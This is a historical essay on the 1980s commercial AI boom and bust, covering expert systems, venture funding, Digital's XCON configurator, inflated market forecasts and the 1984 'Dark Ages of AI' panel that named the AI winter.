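# The collapse of venture funding for AI companies in the late 1980s, and its effect on the field's reputation through the dot-com boom

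## What was sold as artificial intelligence in the 1980s, and who paid for it

Artificial intelligence (AI) first became a sizeable business in the United States in the early 1980s. Investors, large manufacturers and the Department of Defense paid dozens of young companies to build expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists to a narrow problem such as diagnosing an infection or checking a computer order. Other companies sold the special workstations that many of these programs ran on. Most of these companies failed, shrank or changed business between 1987 and 1994, a period of sharply falling funding and interest that the field calls an AI winter.

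A common view is that the failure of this first commercial boom discredited the name "artificial intelligence" and kept the field out of the dot-com boom, the surge of investment in internet and related software companies from about 1995 to early 2000. There is some testimony about the name. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) describes winters in which funding proposals avoided the term AI and used "decision support" or "machine intelligence" instead. In her MIT thesis, *If It Works, It's Not AI*, Phillips (1999) found companies selling AI methods at the height of the dot-com boom with little mention of an AI industry. The thesis draws on more than twenty interviews, news archives and *The Brain Makers*, Harvey Newquist's 1994 history of the business.

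So a company can stop calling its software artificial intelligence without changing the methods behind it. The two claims need separate tests, and both depend on what the companies of the 1980s sold and what their investors needed from them.

### How an expert system runs

An expert system keeps its if-then rules separate from its inference engine, the part that decides which rules apply to the facts at hand and carries them out. One rule in MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that helped doctors choose antibiotics, is roughly this: if the patient has meningitis, the stained culture showed no organisms, the infection may be bacterial and the patient has serious burns, then there is some evidence for a particular bacterium.

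A bank's loan desk makes a simpler case. An applicant earns $5,000 a month and pays $1,000 a month on existing debts. She has held the same job for six years and has missed no payment in the past two. She asks for $30,000, which would cost her $600 a month. Suppose the bank's specialist has supplied four rules:

- Rule 1: if all monthly debt payments, including the new loan, come to less than 40% of income, then the debt is affordable.
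- Rule 2: if the applicant has held her job for at least two years and has missed no payment in the past two years, then she is reliable.
- Rule 3: if the debt is affordable, the applicant is reliable and there is no decision yet, then approve the loan.
- Rule 4: if the debt is affordable, the applicant is reliable, the loan is above $20,000 and there is no decision yet, then send the application to a senior officer.

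In each cycle, the engine compares every rule with the stored facts, lists the rules whose conditions all hold, chooses one, carries it out and stores the result as a new fact. It needs a policy for choosing the rule. In this example, it takes the rule with the most conditions and never runs a rule twice on the same facts.

1. Rules 1 and 2 match, since the payments would total $1,600, or 32% of income. Rule 2 has more conditions, so the engine runs it and stores "reliable".
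2. Only rule 1 still matches. The engine stores "affordable".
3. Rules 3 and 4 now both match. Rule 4 has more conditions, so the application goes to a senior officer, and the engine stores the fact that there is a decision.
4. No rule matches, and the run ends.

If the engine had taken the first matching rule on the list, the same four rules would have approved the loan. Anyone who adds rule 4 therefore has to know how it will interact with rule 3. Commercial systems had hundreds of rules, and the first prototype of a credit-checking system for American Express had 520.

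Reasoning from facts to conclusions in this way is called forward chaining. Backward chaining starts from a possible conclusion such as "approve", finds the rules that would establish it, and asks the user only for the facts those rules need. In either case the program can print the chain of rules behind its answer, which mattered commercially because users distrusted systems that gave results without reasons.

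Knowledge engineers interviewed the specialists, drafted rules and ran them on test cases. According to *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM, they then traced each mistake back through the chain of rules and asked the specialist what to change.

### Shells, applications and Lisp machines

Customers could buy this technology in several forms, including the shell, an expert system without its rules, which they filled with knowledge themselves. Stanford researchers made an early shell, Emycin, by removing the medical knowledge from MYCIN and keeping the reasoning part. Phillips gives a price of $12,000 for M.1, the shell that the California company Teknowledge announced in 1984, and $60,000 for KEE, from nearby IntelliCorp.

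Finished applications came with the rules already in them. In 1985, Palladian Software of Cambridge, Massachusetts, released one called Financial Advisor, which helped companies judge large investment projects and sold for $95,000.

A Lisp machine was a workstation built to run Lisp, the main programming language of American AI research at the time. Lisp tags each piece of data with its type, which gave programmers great freedom but made their programs slow on ordinary computers. Lisp Machines Inc., which had roots in MIT's AI laboratory, sold about a dozen machines in its first year at $100,000 each. Shell and hardware purchases were often linked. KEE, for example, at first ran only on Lisp machines from Symbolics and Xerox, so a customer without one had to buy both.

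The price of a shell was only part of the expense. The major cost of an expert system, as Senator notes, lay in acquiring the specialist's knowledge and putting it into a usable form, and an empty shell left all of that work to the buyer. Most corporate computing departments could not do it without help, so many vendors ended up selling their staff's time as well.

The sums were modest by the standards of the computer industry. Phillips puts sales of expert systems at $74 million in 1985 and the total market for Lisp hardware at $85 million, but warns that reputable magazines printed very different totals for the same year. Senator's figure of about $1 billion for 1985 measures investment, not sales, and probably includes much of what firms such as IBM and General Motors spent on systems for their own use.

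### How venture capital works

Venture capital is money invested in young companies in exchange for shares. The investor gets the money back only if another firm buys the company or the company sells shares to the public for the first time, in an initial public offering (IPO). A venture fund collects money from pension funds, universities and other institutions, typically for ten years, and its managers choose which companies to invest in.

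The supply of venture capital was growing fast as the first AI companies went looking for it. In 1979 the US Department of Labor ruled that pension managers could prudently invest a small part of their money in risky venture funds. *Venture Capital's Role in Financing Innovation* (Lerner and Nanda, 2020) traces much of the industry's growth to this change. *The Economics of the Private Equity Market* (Fenn, Liang and Prowse, 1995) estimates that venture capital outstanding in the United States rose from $3 billion in 1980 to $30 billion in 1994.

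A venture fund usually invests in rounds, each meant to last until the company's next test, and it can refuse the next round. Symbolics, the largest maker of Lisp machines, needed cash in late 1982 but could not raise it until its delayed new model worked. Investors also take seats on the board, which can replace the chief executive. Because the fund has a fixed life, its managers need a sale or an IPO within a few years, whether or not the company is ready.

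They also need a large one. Phillips reports a rule of thumb that venture investors expect about 30% of their companies to fail, 50% to join the "walking dead", which survive without ever being worth much, and the rest to be winners. These are expectations rather than actual outcomes, but Lerner and Nanda also note that a few deals generate most of the returns.

Take a fund that puts $1 million into each of ten companies and aims to triple its $10 million. Three return nothing. Five return their cost. The last two have to supply the missing $25 million, or $12.5 million each:

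3 × $0 + 5 × $1 million + 2 × $12.5 million = $30 million

If one of those two only returns its cost, the other has to bring in $24 million. Tripling the money over ten years comes to only about 11.6% a year, before management fees. Since nobody knows beforehand which two companies will succeed, the fund's managers want each of the ten to have a chance of growing twelvefold.

Venture investors pressed expert system companies for products because a consulting business can seldom grow quickly. If each knowledge engineer brings in $150,000 a year and costs $120,000, a company needs ten times as many engineers to make ten times the profit, and in the mid-1980s people with AI experience were scarce and expensive. A shell costs a great deal to write, but the thousandth copy costs little more than its disk and manual. At M.1's price of $12,000, another thousand sales would bring in $12 million without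 another programmer. But customers could not get the products to work without consulting, and Phillips counts this conflict among the main reasons the industry stumbled.

The arithmetic also affects what "failure" means in the history of these companies. A firm with forty employees, loyal customers and a small, steady profit disappoints a venture fund, but its owners might be content with it if they had never taken the fund's money.

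### Three sources of money

Venture funds and large companies both paid for the boom. The large companies hoped to use or resell the technology, and they bought shares directly. In 1984 General Motors paid $3 million for 11% of Teknowledge, which valued the company at about $27 million. The same year Digital Equipment paid $2 million for a tenth of Carnegie Group, a year-old company from Carnegie Mellon University. Digital had been encouraged by XCON, the expert system that configured its computer orders.

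Shareholders of this kind wanted custom working systems more than a profitable exit. According to Phillips, Carnegie Group's dependence on its corporate owners made it hard to develop a general product. Ford put about $14 million into Inference, a Los Angeles company, in 1985, but that total covered development contracts and technology transfer agreements as well as shares, so part of it was payment for work rather than investment.

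The third source was the government, above all DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It funded the university laboratories that most of the founders came from. It was also a large customer, both directly and through the laboratories and military contractors that bought AI products with federal money. In 1983 it began the Strategic Computing Initiative, promising Congress military uses for AI. Chuck Williams, a founder of Inference, told Phillips that the program gave aerospace firms $700 million to become expert in AI, though this is his recollection, not a budget figure. Communications of the ACM calls the whole boom a government-funded bubble. That description fits the makers of Lisp machines better than it fits Inference, which found DARPA work hard to get and turned to corporate customers early.

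A government contract doesn't require a company to be sold or go public, but the funding stops when the agency changes its priorities, as DARPA did in the late 1980s. Many companies drew on two or three of these sources at once, but this protected them less than it seemed to, because losing a government order lowered sales, which made the next venture round harder to raise.

### Timeline, 1980 to 2000

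Judging by the dates, which come mostly from Phillips, the industry did not collapse all at once. AICorp, which sold database query software and later an expert-system shell, went public three years after Lisp Machines Inc. filed for bankruptcy. Carnegie Group and Inference did not go public until 1995.

| Year | Events |
|---|---|
| 1980 | Symbolics, Lisp Machines Inc. and IntelliGenetics (later IntelliCorp) start business |
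| 1981 | Stanford researchers found Teknowledge; Japan begins its Fifth Generation Project, a national AI program that alarms American competitors |
| 1983 | DARPA begins the Strategic Computing Initiative; IntelliGenetics raises $9 million in the first IPO of an AI company |
| 1984 | Palladian, Gold Hill and Neuron Data start business; Symbolics goes public |
| 1986 | Teknowledge goes public |
| 1987 | Lisp Machines Inc. files for bankruptcy; DARPA abandons its self-driving vehicle project |
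| 1989 | Palladian closes |
| 1990 | AICorp raises $21.4 million in its IPO |
| 1993 | Symbolics files for bankruptcy |
| 1995 | Carnegie Group and Inference go public; venture investment begins a steep five-year climb |
| 1996 | i2 Technologies, a planning-software company whose founder came from Texas Instruments' AI laboratory, goes public |
| 1998 | The British firm Logica agrees to buy Carnegie Group for $35 million |
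| 2000 | The dot-com boom ends and venture investment falls |

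## XCON at Digital Equipment: the success that investors copied

Digital Equipment, a Massachusetts computer maker, let its customers choose nearly every part of a machine. A typical VAX-11/780, the first model in the VAX line, had about 90 of the roughly 420 components Digital supported, and most of the systems the company sold were one of a kind. Before the factory could build one, someone had to check that the order included every cable, controller and cabinet the other parts needed, and decide where each part went. Digital tried several times to automate this work with ordinary programs and failed each time.

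John McDermott, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, developed the program that succeeded. He called it R1, and the production version became known as XCON. In the 1980s it was the example usually given to show that expert systems saved money. According to Communications of the ACM, almost every textbook or magazine discussion of expert systems explained that XCON had shortened VAX delivery times by months.

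### How R1 completed an order

In *R1*, McDermott (1980) distinguishes facts about components from constraints on how they fit together. Each component had about eight relevant properties, such as its voltage or the number of devices it could support, for a total of more than 3,300 facts. R1 looked up these facts in a database, while McDermott wrote the constraints as rules.

The program went through an order in much the same stages as Digital's own specialists. It corrected gross errors, filled the main cabinets, filled the expansion cabinets, assigned connection panels, laid out the floor and chose the cables. Each stage consisted of smaller tasks with their own rules. One task was to give every circuit module in a cabinet its power supply. Nine rules covered it, and four of them, in simplified form, were these:

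- Rule A: if a module in the cabinet needs a power supply and none is available, find one with the right voltage and frequency and add it to the order.
- Rule B: if a module needs a power supply and one is available, put it in the space reserved for it.
- Rule C: if the module is a unibus adaptor, which connects the computer to peripheral devices, and a power supply is available but the regulator it requires is not, add that regulator to the order.
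- Rule D: if the module is a unibus adaptor and both the power supply and the regulator are available, install them together.

Suppose a customer has ordered a Unibus adaptor but neither of the parts that power it, and R1 has already placed the adaptor in its cabinet.

1. Only rule A matches. R1 adds a power supply to the order.
2. Rules B and C now match. Like the loan program in the previous section, R1 runs the more specific rule, so it takes C and adds the regulator.
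3. Rules B and D match. D is more specific, and R1 installs the power supply and the regulator.
4. The adaptor has what it needs, so R1 goes on to the next module. When no module is left, it closes the task.

If nobody had told McDermott about the regulator, R1 would have run rule B at the second step and printed a neat diagram of a machine with a part missing.

An average order took about 1,050 steps of this kind. R1 rarely had to undo one, because the specialists' knowledge was nearly always enough to pick an acceptable next step. The exception was packing modules into boxes of limited size, where the program sometimes tried several arrangements. McDermott contrasts R1 with systems such as MYCIN, which had to form possible explanations and test them against the evidence.

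### From prototype to factory

At first nobody at Digital would pay for the project. McDermott recalls in *The Formative Years* (1981) that he and a colleague visited the company in December 1978 and offered to build a small prototype to show that the approach could work. The prototype took about three person-months to build. By April 1979 it had some 250 rules and could configure simple orders, and Digital agreed to support further work.

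McDermott guessed that the prototype had half the knowledge it needed. Five months later, its rules had tripled to about 750. The specialists had assured him that they had told him everything relevant, but they thought of the exceptions only when they saw R1's mistakes. Most of these exceptions seemed obvious once someone had mentioned them.

McDermott's 1980 papers give 772 rules for the first working version of XCON. Of these, 480 concerned configuration, and the other 292 handled general chores such as counting parts and printing the results. The figure of 480 in later histories is correct for the configuration rules, but it leaves out more than a third of the program.

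In October and November 1979, Digital tested R1 on 50 recent orders. Six specialists checked the results and found 12 mistakes, all easy to correct. The company put the program into regular use in January 1980, and by April McDermott could report that specialists had rejected only nine of more than 300 further configurations.

R1's record then got worse. Between May and December 1980, as R1 spread to all of Digital's final assembly plants in the United States, staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. The reports fell into five groups of roughly equal size: wrong component data, wrong rules, missing rules, data-entry errors by staff, and misunderstandings by the person reporting. If each report concerned one problem, R1's rules or data were at fault in about 24% of orders. Many people at Digital had expected R1 to get at least 90% of orders right by then. McDermott said this was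 because R1 had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders when it passed its test.

Some complaints were about what R1 was designed to do, not its accuracy. About a fifth of orders arrived incomplete, and McDermott had designed R1 to add the missing parts. The plants preferred to assemble what they could and ask the customer about the rest, so his team changed the program to configure such orders a second time without the additions.

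### Why upkeep grew

By the end of 1980, Digital had 12 people running and extending R1. Five maintained the program, three collected component data, three worked on how other departments would use it, and one managed the group. New programmers needed about three months to become proficient in OPS5, the rule language. Communications of the ACM reports that by 1989 Digital had 59 technical staff maintaining the rules and infrastructure of its internal expert systems. XCON was only one of those systems, but it had also grown much larger.

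One cause was how fast the products changed. The best outside account is *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993), by AT&T engineers who built a similar program for telephone equipment. It cites Digital's estimate that 40–50% of R1's product knowledge changed every year, and puts the number of rules at up to 6,000. Some of AT&T's own products changed nearly as fast. A configurator that cannot handle a new product is of little use to the salespeople, so the product designers in effect set the programmers' deadlines.

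| Date | Rules | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 | Prototype for simple orders |
| September 1979 | about 750 | Specialists supplied the exceptions |
| Mid-1980 | about 500 | McDermott's team rewrote the program |
| December 1980 | about 850 | New features, and rules for cases that users had reported |
| Later estimates | up to 6,000 | Digital extended XCON and kept up with its products |

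If the maintainers left and a random 40% of the knowledge changed each year, 60% of the rules would still be right after one year and 36% after two. An average order draws on some 300 different rules, so the program would be giving wrong answers long before then.

The rules also affected one another. A later XCON rule, which the University of Auckland reproduces in rough English, helps decide whether a disk can go into a particular cabinet. One condition is that the computer is not one of five named VAX models. Whenever Digital launched another model, somebody had to decide whether to add it to that list and any others like it. A new rule could also take over cases from an old one, as rule D does from rule B.

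In 1980 McDermott thought this was a minor difficulty. He wrote that changes rarely had bad side effects, because most rules responded to features that were present in a situation, and the effects that did occur usually stayed within one small task. But the program then had fewer than 800 rules, most of which he had written himself. Even those had become so tangled that when he and three colleagues rewrote the program that year, they removed about 150 rules just by merging duplicates and simplifying. According to Wright and colleagues, Digital's product knowledge later became too complex for any one person to maintain, and the company divided the rules into modules so that its staff could specialise.

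### What investors could infer from XCON

Digital's best-known claim was that XCON and a related system together saved it more than $40 million a year. The figure is the company's own and may well be too high, but even a fifth of it would have covered the cost of the maintenance staff. At $120,000 a year each, the salary-and-overhead figure used earlier for a knowledge engineer, the 59 maintainers would have cost about $7 million a year.

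Few other companies could expect such a result. The savings from a configurator depend mainly on how many orders it handles, while upkeep costs depend on how complicated the products are and how often they change. A manufacturer with products as complicated as Digital's but a tenth of the orders might save $4 million a year and still need most of the $7 million staff. Communications of the ACM concludes that few companies could sustain an investment like Digital's.

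Digital also had advantages that no vendor could sell to its customers. Configuring orders was an expensive problem that came up with every sale, and technicians could check an answer by building the machine. The company employed people who knew the constraints and could spend hours checking R1's output. Its university partner took the risk of building the prototype and did almost all the development until the end of 1980. DARPA had paid for the research behind the rule language.

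R1's success also depended partly on luck. McDermott and Digital nearly started with the older PDP-11 computers, which were the more serious configuration problem for the company. The PDP-11 line had more than ten times as many components as the line they chose, and vaguer constraints on combining them. McDermott thought Digital would probably never have adopted R1 if they had started there. If the choice between two product lines at one company could decide the outcome, investors had little reason to assume that the method would work for banks, insurers and oil companies.

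The small initial effort was also misleading. R1 passed its test after less than one person-year of programming, but most of the later work went into collecting data, fitting the program into the company and explaining it to the people it affected. McDermott, who wrote that when experts are finished "they're dead," worried that R1's supporters expected a finished program.

XCON was weak evidence for the businesses that investors were financing. Digital used Carnegie Mellon's rule language and ran the program on its own computers, first a large PDP-10 and then a VAX, rather than buying a commercial shell or a Lisp machine. The Lisp version was slow on the VAX, taking about 15 minutes of processor time per order when Digital wanted less than two. The solution was to rewrite the rule language's software in BLISS, a conventional systems programming language, which tests suggested would cut the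 time to about a minute and a half.

The $40 million went to a user of the technology. A company selling shells would have earned the price of the shell plus any consulting fees. To grow as fast as a venture fund needed, it had to find hundreds or thousands of customers who could do what Digital had done, most of them without help from a university like Carnegie Mellon. McDermott helped start one such vendor, Carnegie Group, in which Digital had its 10% stake.

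Configuration was still a reasonable use of the technology. AT&T's manual process had taken seven to fourteen days to get specifications for one product to the factory, and the program that replaced it could send a valid order at the push of a button. But AT&T, like Digital, had its own product experts and a research laboratory, Bell Labs, which supplied the software for representing the experts' knowledge.

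### What became of other early expert systems

*A Natural History of Expert Systems* (1989) describes XCON as still in use and as one of the most successful expert systems ever built. Most of its contemporaries did less well. The main evidence is a survey by Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, which followed systems that companies had built in the early and mid-1980s. Gill drew his sample from a 1987 catalogue of commercial applications, located an important subset of the systems by telephone, and gathered detailed information on each.

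About a third were still thriving in 1992. Most of the others had fallen into disuse or their owners had abandoned them. Gill found that failure to meet technical or economic goals did not explain the short lives of many of these systems. The most significant causes were organisational:

- Users did not accept the system.
- The company could not keep the people who had developed it.
- The project ran into trouble when it passed from development to maintenance.
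- The company's priorities changed.

The main causes were therefore organisational, at least in this sample. This is evidence against the simple explanation that expert systems disappeared because they did not work. The sample probably doesn't represent every expert system of the period, though, because a catalogue of applications is likely to miss projects that failed before anyone thought them worth listing. Fewer than a third of all the systems that companies attempted may have survived. It is also hard to judge how poor a survival rate of a third is without knowing how much ordinary business software from 1987 was still running five years later.

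Organisational and technical causes are also harder to separate than they look. When a company loses the developers of an accounting program, it can usually hire others who know the language and the subject. An expert system built in an unusual language, with hundreds of interacting rules taken from interviews with one specialist, is much harder to hand over. If its knowledge goes out of date about as fast as XCON's did, losing two or three people can make it unusable. Gill's respondents could truthfully report that the system had worked and that management had let it fall out of use, even though the technology had made it so dependent on those people.

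Companies nevertheless kept building expert systems. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published records of 440 in use. Of the papers describing them, 97% had appeared since 1986, most of them while vendors were getting into difficulty. The count doesn't measure how long the systems lasted, because one that was running when someone described it may have gone out of use a year later. Firms are also more likely to publish their successes. Still, the count shows that customers had not given up on the method when investors did.

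Many of the working systems were probably much smaller than XCON. In a survey of British business for the Alvey programme, Britain's publicly funded computing initiative of the 1980s, d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins found that the projects in operation were relatively simple in form and scope. Their results also supported the view of Tim Johnson, a market analyst at Ovum, that British shells for personal computers dominated the market and that workstations with American software had made very little impact. This suited firms with modest problems and cheap computers, but it meant little demand for $60,000 shells or even more expensive workstations.

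## Press coverage and market forecasts, 1983 to 1986

By the mid-1980s, investors expected far more of the AI market than small systems on cheap computers could deliver. Much of their optimism came from magazines, newspapers and market forecasts. A book about Japan had prompted some of the earliest excitement.

### The Fifth Generation scare

In 1983 the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum, whose group had developed MYCIN, and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, a book about a ten-year project in which the Japanese government planned to spend about $500 million on new computers and AI software. Feigenbaum and McCorduck argued that knowledge was becoming more important to a nation's wealth than raw materials, and that Japan, which had few raw materials, had to build a "knowledge industry". They concluded that the project was Japan's attempt to become the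 world's dominant industrial power. They warned that the United States might end up as "the first great postindustrial agrarian society" without a large project of its own.

*Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) finds little basis for the alarm, because the Japanese had planned basic research, not commercial products. The project's planners had consulted Feigenbaum, and he gave an invited speech at its 1981 launch in Tokyo, praising it and calling for more international collaboration. Once home, he toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn them about it. He had co-founded Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, so he stood to gain if American companies and agencies began buying expert systems.

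Joseph Weizenbaum, an AI researcher, wrote in a 1983 review of the book that Japan's ambitions were not new. Two American pioneers, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, had described them in 1958 as nearly achieved.

The warning still prompted new spending on research. Thirteen American corporations formed a research consortium to compete with the Japanese, and DARPA began the Strategic Computing Initiative, which Garvey describes as a billion-dollar program. Britain started the $500 million Alvey programme, and the European Community planned to spend $1.5 billion over five years. Feigenbaum later said that his book "definitely helped sell" the DARPA program by winning over congressional staff. He is not a neutral judge, but others at the time also credited the scare. Roberts (1983) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the trade magazine Mini-Micro Systems, that AI was in the public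 eye largely because of the Japanese project, and that money was suddenly arriving from government and industry.

### Headlines and sales claims

In 1982 Business Week wrote that a "second computer age" was about to begin. Two years later it ran a cover story headlined "AI: It's Here," just before the convention of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, in Austin, Texas. Johnson (1984) covered the convention in *Thinking About Thinking*. Attendance had grown from about 800 at the society's first conference in 1980 to more than 3,000 in Austin. Two thirds of the 1984 attendees came from outside academia, and most of the newcomers paid $175 a session for beginners' tutorials. The society handed out bumper stickers that read "Artificial Intelligence: It's for Real."

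The sales claims in the exhibition hall went further. The brochure for a product called TIMM read "We've built a better brain" and added that expert systems "don't get sick, resign, or take early retirement." Inference's brochure for its shell, ART, included the line "Artificial intelligence has finally come of age." Johnson found IBM, Xerox and Digital Equipment more restrained. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s, sat through a demonstration of ART with his eyes closed. He had told Johnson before the convention that he had never thought the problems were almost solved, and that AI might take as long as genetics, which took about a century to get from Mendel's peas to the structure of DNA.

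General magazines made their claims more soberly but rarely explained how shallow the programs' knowledge was. In *The State of the Art* (1984), Johnson mentions articles in Newsweek, Fortune, National Geographic and Playboy. The articles reported that Caduceus, a medical program, held 80% of the knowledge in internal medicine, and that Prospector, a geological one, had found valuable mineral deposits that human specialists had overlooked. But Prospector, for example, had rules about ore deposits and no information about what sedimentation is.

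Publicity brought in customers. Feigenbaum told Johnson that companies used to phone him several times a week, wanting to send him a trainee, commission a project or obtain software, until he realised, "This sounds like a company." Investors were also easy to find. "In 1980 and '81 it was biotechnology," he said of the venture capitalists. "Now it is AI." Phillips points out that AI executives had no reason to calm the excitement while it brought them buyers and funding.

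Attendance at AI conferences kept growing. Time's *How to Clone an Expert* reported that 10,000 people, including investment bankers and military officers, attended an international AI conference in Los Angeles in August 1985. In the article, MIT researcher Randall Davis called an expert system "the closest thing to cloning a human mind."

By January 1986, coverage had reached local newspapers through the Associated Press. In *Thinking Machines*, a feature for the agency's Sunday pages, Wetlaufer (1986) described "thinking" computers as a $250 million-a-year business with about 600 companies. She reported Palladian's claim that its Financial Advisor had the analytic abilities of many high-priced MBAs. One customer thought the program could replace an MBA, but Palladian's chairman, Philip Cooper, said it could not make the decision. The head of investor relations at Symbolics told her that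 the $95,000 program had "brought artificial intelligence to the common man."

Wetlaufer also said that Ford's $14 million agreement was with both Carnegie Group and Inference. If she was right, Inference's share was less than the $14 million Phillips's account suggests.

### What the forecasts counted

Market forecasts gave reporters impressive numbers, and the forecasters in turn relied partly on the press. The market research firm INPUT based its forecast on interviews with vendors and on more than twenty periodicals, newspapers and government reports. INPUT's *Information Services Markets Artificial Intelligence 1985-1990* (1985) lists the Japanese threat first among the reasons to expect growth. Many journalists had by then played down the threat, but INPUT replied that Americans had once made most of their own televisions and cars too.

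INPUT expected customers to increase their spending on AI software and services from $115 million in 1985 to $885 million in 1990, growth of about 50% a year. Of the 1990 figure, $496 million was for professional services, meaning mostly the time of skilled staff, and $195 million was for software products. So even if INPUT was right, dozens of companies would be competing for a rather small market in the packaged products that venture investors wanted them to sell.

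Other forecasters were much bolder. Phillips found 1986 forecasts for the 1990 market that ranged from $2 billion, in the magazine Financial World, to $12 billion, from the consulting firm Arthur D. Little. According to Wetlaufer, Arthur D. Little also predicted $126 billion by 2005. To reach that from her $250 million, the industry would have had to grow by more than 36% a year for twenty years. Arthur D. Little had a stake in the industry, since its own AI centre was developing systems for NASA and for stockbrokers.

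The best later evidence on the size of the market is a US Commerce Department study, the *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry*, which combined a survey with expert advice and gives totals for 1993. The figures are hard to compare because they count different things:

| Amount | Year | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $115 million | 1985 | Customers' spending on AI software and services | INPUT |
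| $250 million | About 1985 | The US AI business, probably including hardware | Wetlaufer |
| $800 million | 1990, forecast in 1986 | Expert system revenues | Phillips |
| $885 million | 1990, forecast in 1985 | Customers' spending on AI software and services | INPUT |
| $2–12 billion | 1990, forecast in 1986 | "The AI market", not defined | Phillips |
| About $400 million | Probably 1989 or 1990 | "Actual revenue", not defined | Phillips |
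| Just over $200 million | 1993 | North American vendors' sales and licence fees | Commerce Department |
| About $600 million | 1993 | The same, plus systems that organisations built for themselves | Commerce Department |
| About $900 million | 1993 | The world market, including in-house systems | Commerce Department |

The 1986 forecasts were five to thirty times too high when measured against Phillips's $400 million, but she gives no year for that figure. She cites a Wall Street Journal article of 5 July 1990, too early for that year's total to be known, so the figure must be for an earlier year, probably 1989, or an estimate for 1990. It is also unclear what the figure covers. Her rough chart of industry revenues up to 1990 has a scale that runs to $1.2 billion, so the chart may well include revenue that the $400 million leaves out.

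The Commerce Department found that vendors' revenues more than doubled between 1988 and 1993. If they ended at just over $200 million, they started at roughly $100 million or less. The $400 million therefore probably includes hardware, in-house work or both. Vendors' sales of software and services in 1990 were more likely between $100 million and $200 million, so even INPUT's forecast, the most cautious of those for AI as a whole, was at least four times too high.

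Vendors as a group sold more in 1993 than in 1988, so "collapse" cannot mean a fall in their total sales. But they were not making money. Four publicly held vendors whose accounts the department examined lost $106 million on sales of $473 million over those six years, and dozens of others entered and left the market. An investor who had paid a price based on growth of 50% a year would have called this a disaster.

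### Doubts among investors and users

Some investors had doubts from the start. At a 1983 MIT colloquium on the business uses of AI, the venture capitalist Frederick Adler called the field "faddish" and asked what needs it would meet. William Janeway, an investment banker, told the same audience that only some parts of AI's future deserved financing, and that these might be the ones that "by definition no longer are Artificial Intelligence." According to Phillips, all the speakers were broadly optimistic about the technology but could not say when companies selling it would make money.

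Four years before the first large bankruptcy, Janeway predicted that profitable uses of AI would lose the label because they would have become ordinary products. If he was right, a company that dropped the label in the 1990s was not necessarily distancing itself from a scandal.

Some companies were already hiding their use of AI in early 1986. Marla McDonald, an AI specialist at Arthur D. Little, told Wetlaufer that "companies don't want their clients to know they use artificial intelligence" because they were afraid the public would imagine "a Wizard of Oz pulling the strings" or computers running wild. This is one person's testimony, but her explanation that clients might find AI too powerful is the opposite of the common account of the 1990s, which is that customers thought it did not work.

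INPUT warned that a single user might need $80,000 of software and a $30,000 workstation, and that without enough trained knowledge engineers, expert systems might "come to a grinding halt." It advised vendors to replace AI jargon with terms data-processing staff already knew, and to make their products run on computers customers already owned.

### The "Dark Ages" panel

The closing session of the 1984 conference in Austin was a discussion of whether AI was heading for a dark age. Drew McDermott of Yale chaired it, and John McDermott, who built XCON, also spoke. The transcript, *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), describes a "deep unease" among experienced researchers about how much people now expected of them.

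Drew McDermott then described a worst-case scenario for the next five years. The Strategic Computing Initiative would collapse because its self-driving vehicles did not work, and Japan would give up on the Fifth Generation. Every startup would fail, large companies such as Texas Instruments would lose interest, and funding for AI research would dry up. Researchers would rush to rename their projects. Some people, he said, called this the "AI Winter". He thought neither this scenario nor "even a milder version of it" was likely.

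Events at the end of the decade partly followed this scenario, though Communications of the ACM says they happened just as he had described. DARPA abandoned its vehicle project, but several of the startups survived, and research money did not disappear. The Commerce Department puts American spending on AI research at just over $200 million a year from 1990, with the federal government paying about three quarters.

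The origin of the term is also less certain than popular histories suggest. An archived Wikipedia article, *AI winter*, traces it to this session and credits the warning to Roger Schank of Yale and Marvin Minsky of MIT. But the transcript doesn't list Minsky as a speaker, and Drew McDermott treated the phrase as already in use. Schank later recalled running a panel on "the coming AI winter" in 1982. He may have applied the name in hindsight, because it plays on "nuclear winter", a phrase scientists introduced only in 1983.

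The panellists disagreed about who could do the damage. Mitchell Waldrop, a reporter for Science magazine, defended his profession against researchers who thought the coverage was abysmal. He said the main problem was that reporters and researchers cared about different things, rather than deadlines or sensational headlines. The public, he said, worried about jobs, privacy and control, and hardly distinguished AI from computers in general. He advised researchers to address these fears themselves and to work out what a good story about AI would contain. He warned that a reporter who heard only about an expert system going on sale the next month would be suspicious.

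Schank called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant." He said people had always overestimated computers, whatever they read in Time. He was afraid of big business instead. Xerox, Exxon, Hewlett-Packard and others were setting up AI groups, but there were too few trained people to staff them, and some of those hired had done little more than read a book. When these groups produced less than their employers expected, he said, company presidents would complain to senior Defense Department officials that they had spent millions on AI and got nothing. The government would then cut research funding, even if the technology had only needed more time.

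John McDermott doubted that disappointment would have this effect. The potential customers he met were cautious, and he often had to suggest more ambitious uses than they did. He thought that people with false expectations would become better informed and carry on if some of the systems proved useful. When someone in the audience asked for successful examples other than XCON, he named several, including the telephone maintenance program ACE and the Drilling Advisor, but he did not know how much their owners used them or what the programs saved.

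Ronald Ohlander of DARPA correctly predicted a shakeout among the makers of AI machines and expert systems. He also expected government funding to hold steady or grow, but DARPA began cutting AI funding a few years later.

Schank was largely right about the companies. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*, from later in the decade, says that corporate research departments had built showy prototypes on exotic hardware when their employers wanted solutions to business problems. Some "once gung-ho companies" then turned against AI as expensive and impractical. The second half of his argument has less support. Communications of the ACM attributes DARPA's retreat to disappointing projects and budget cuts, and does not mention complaints from company presidents.

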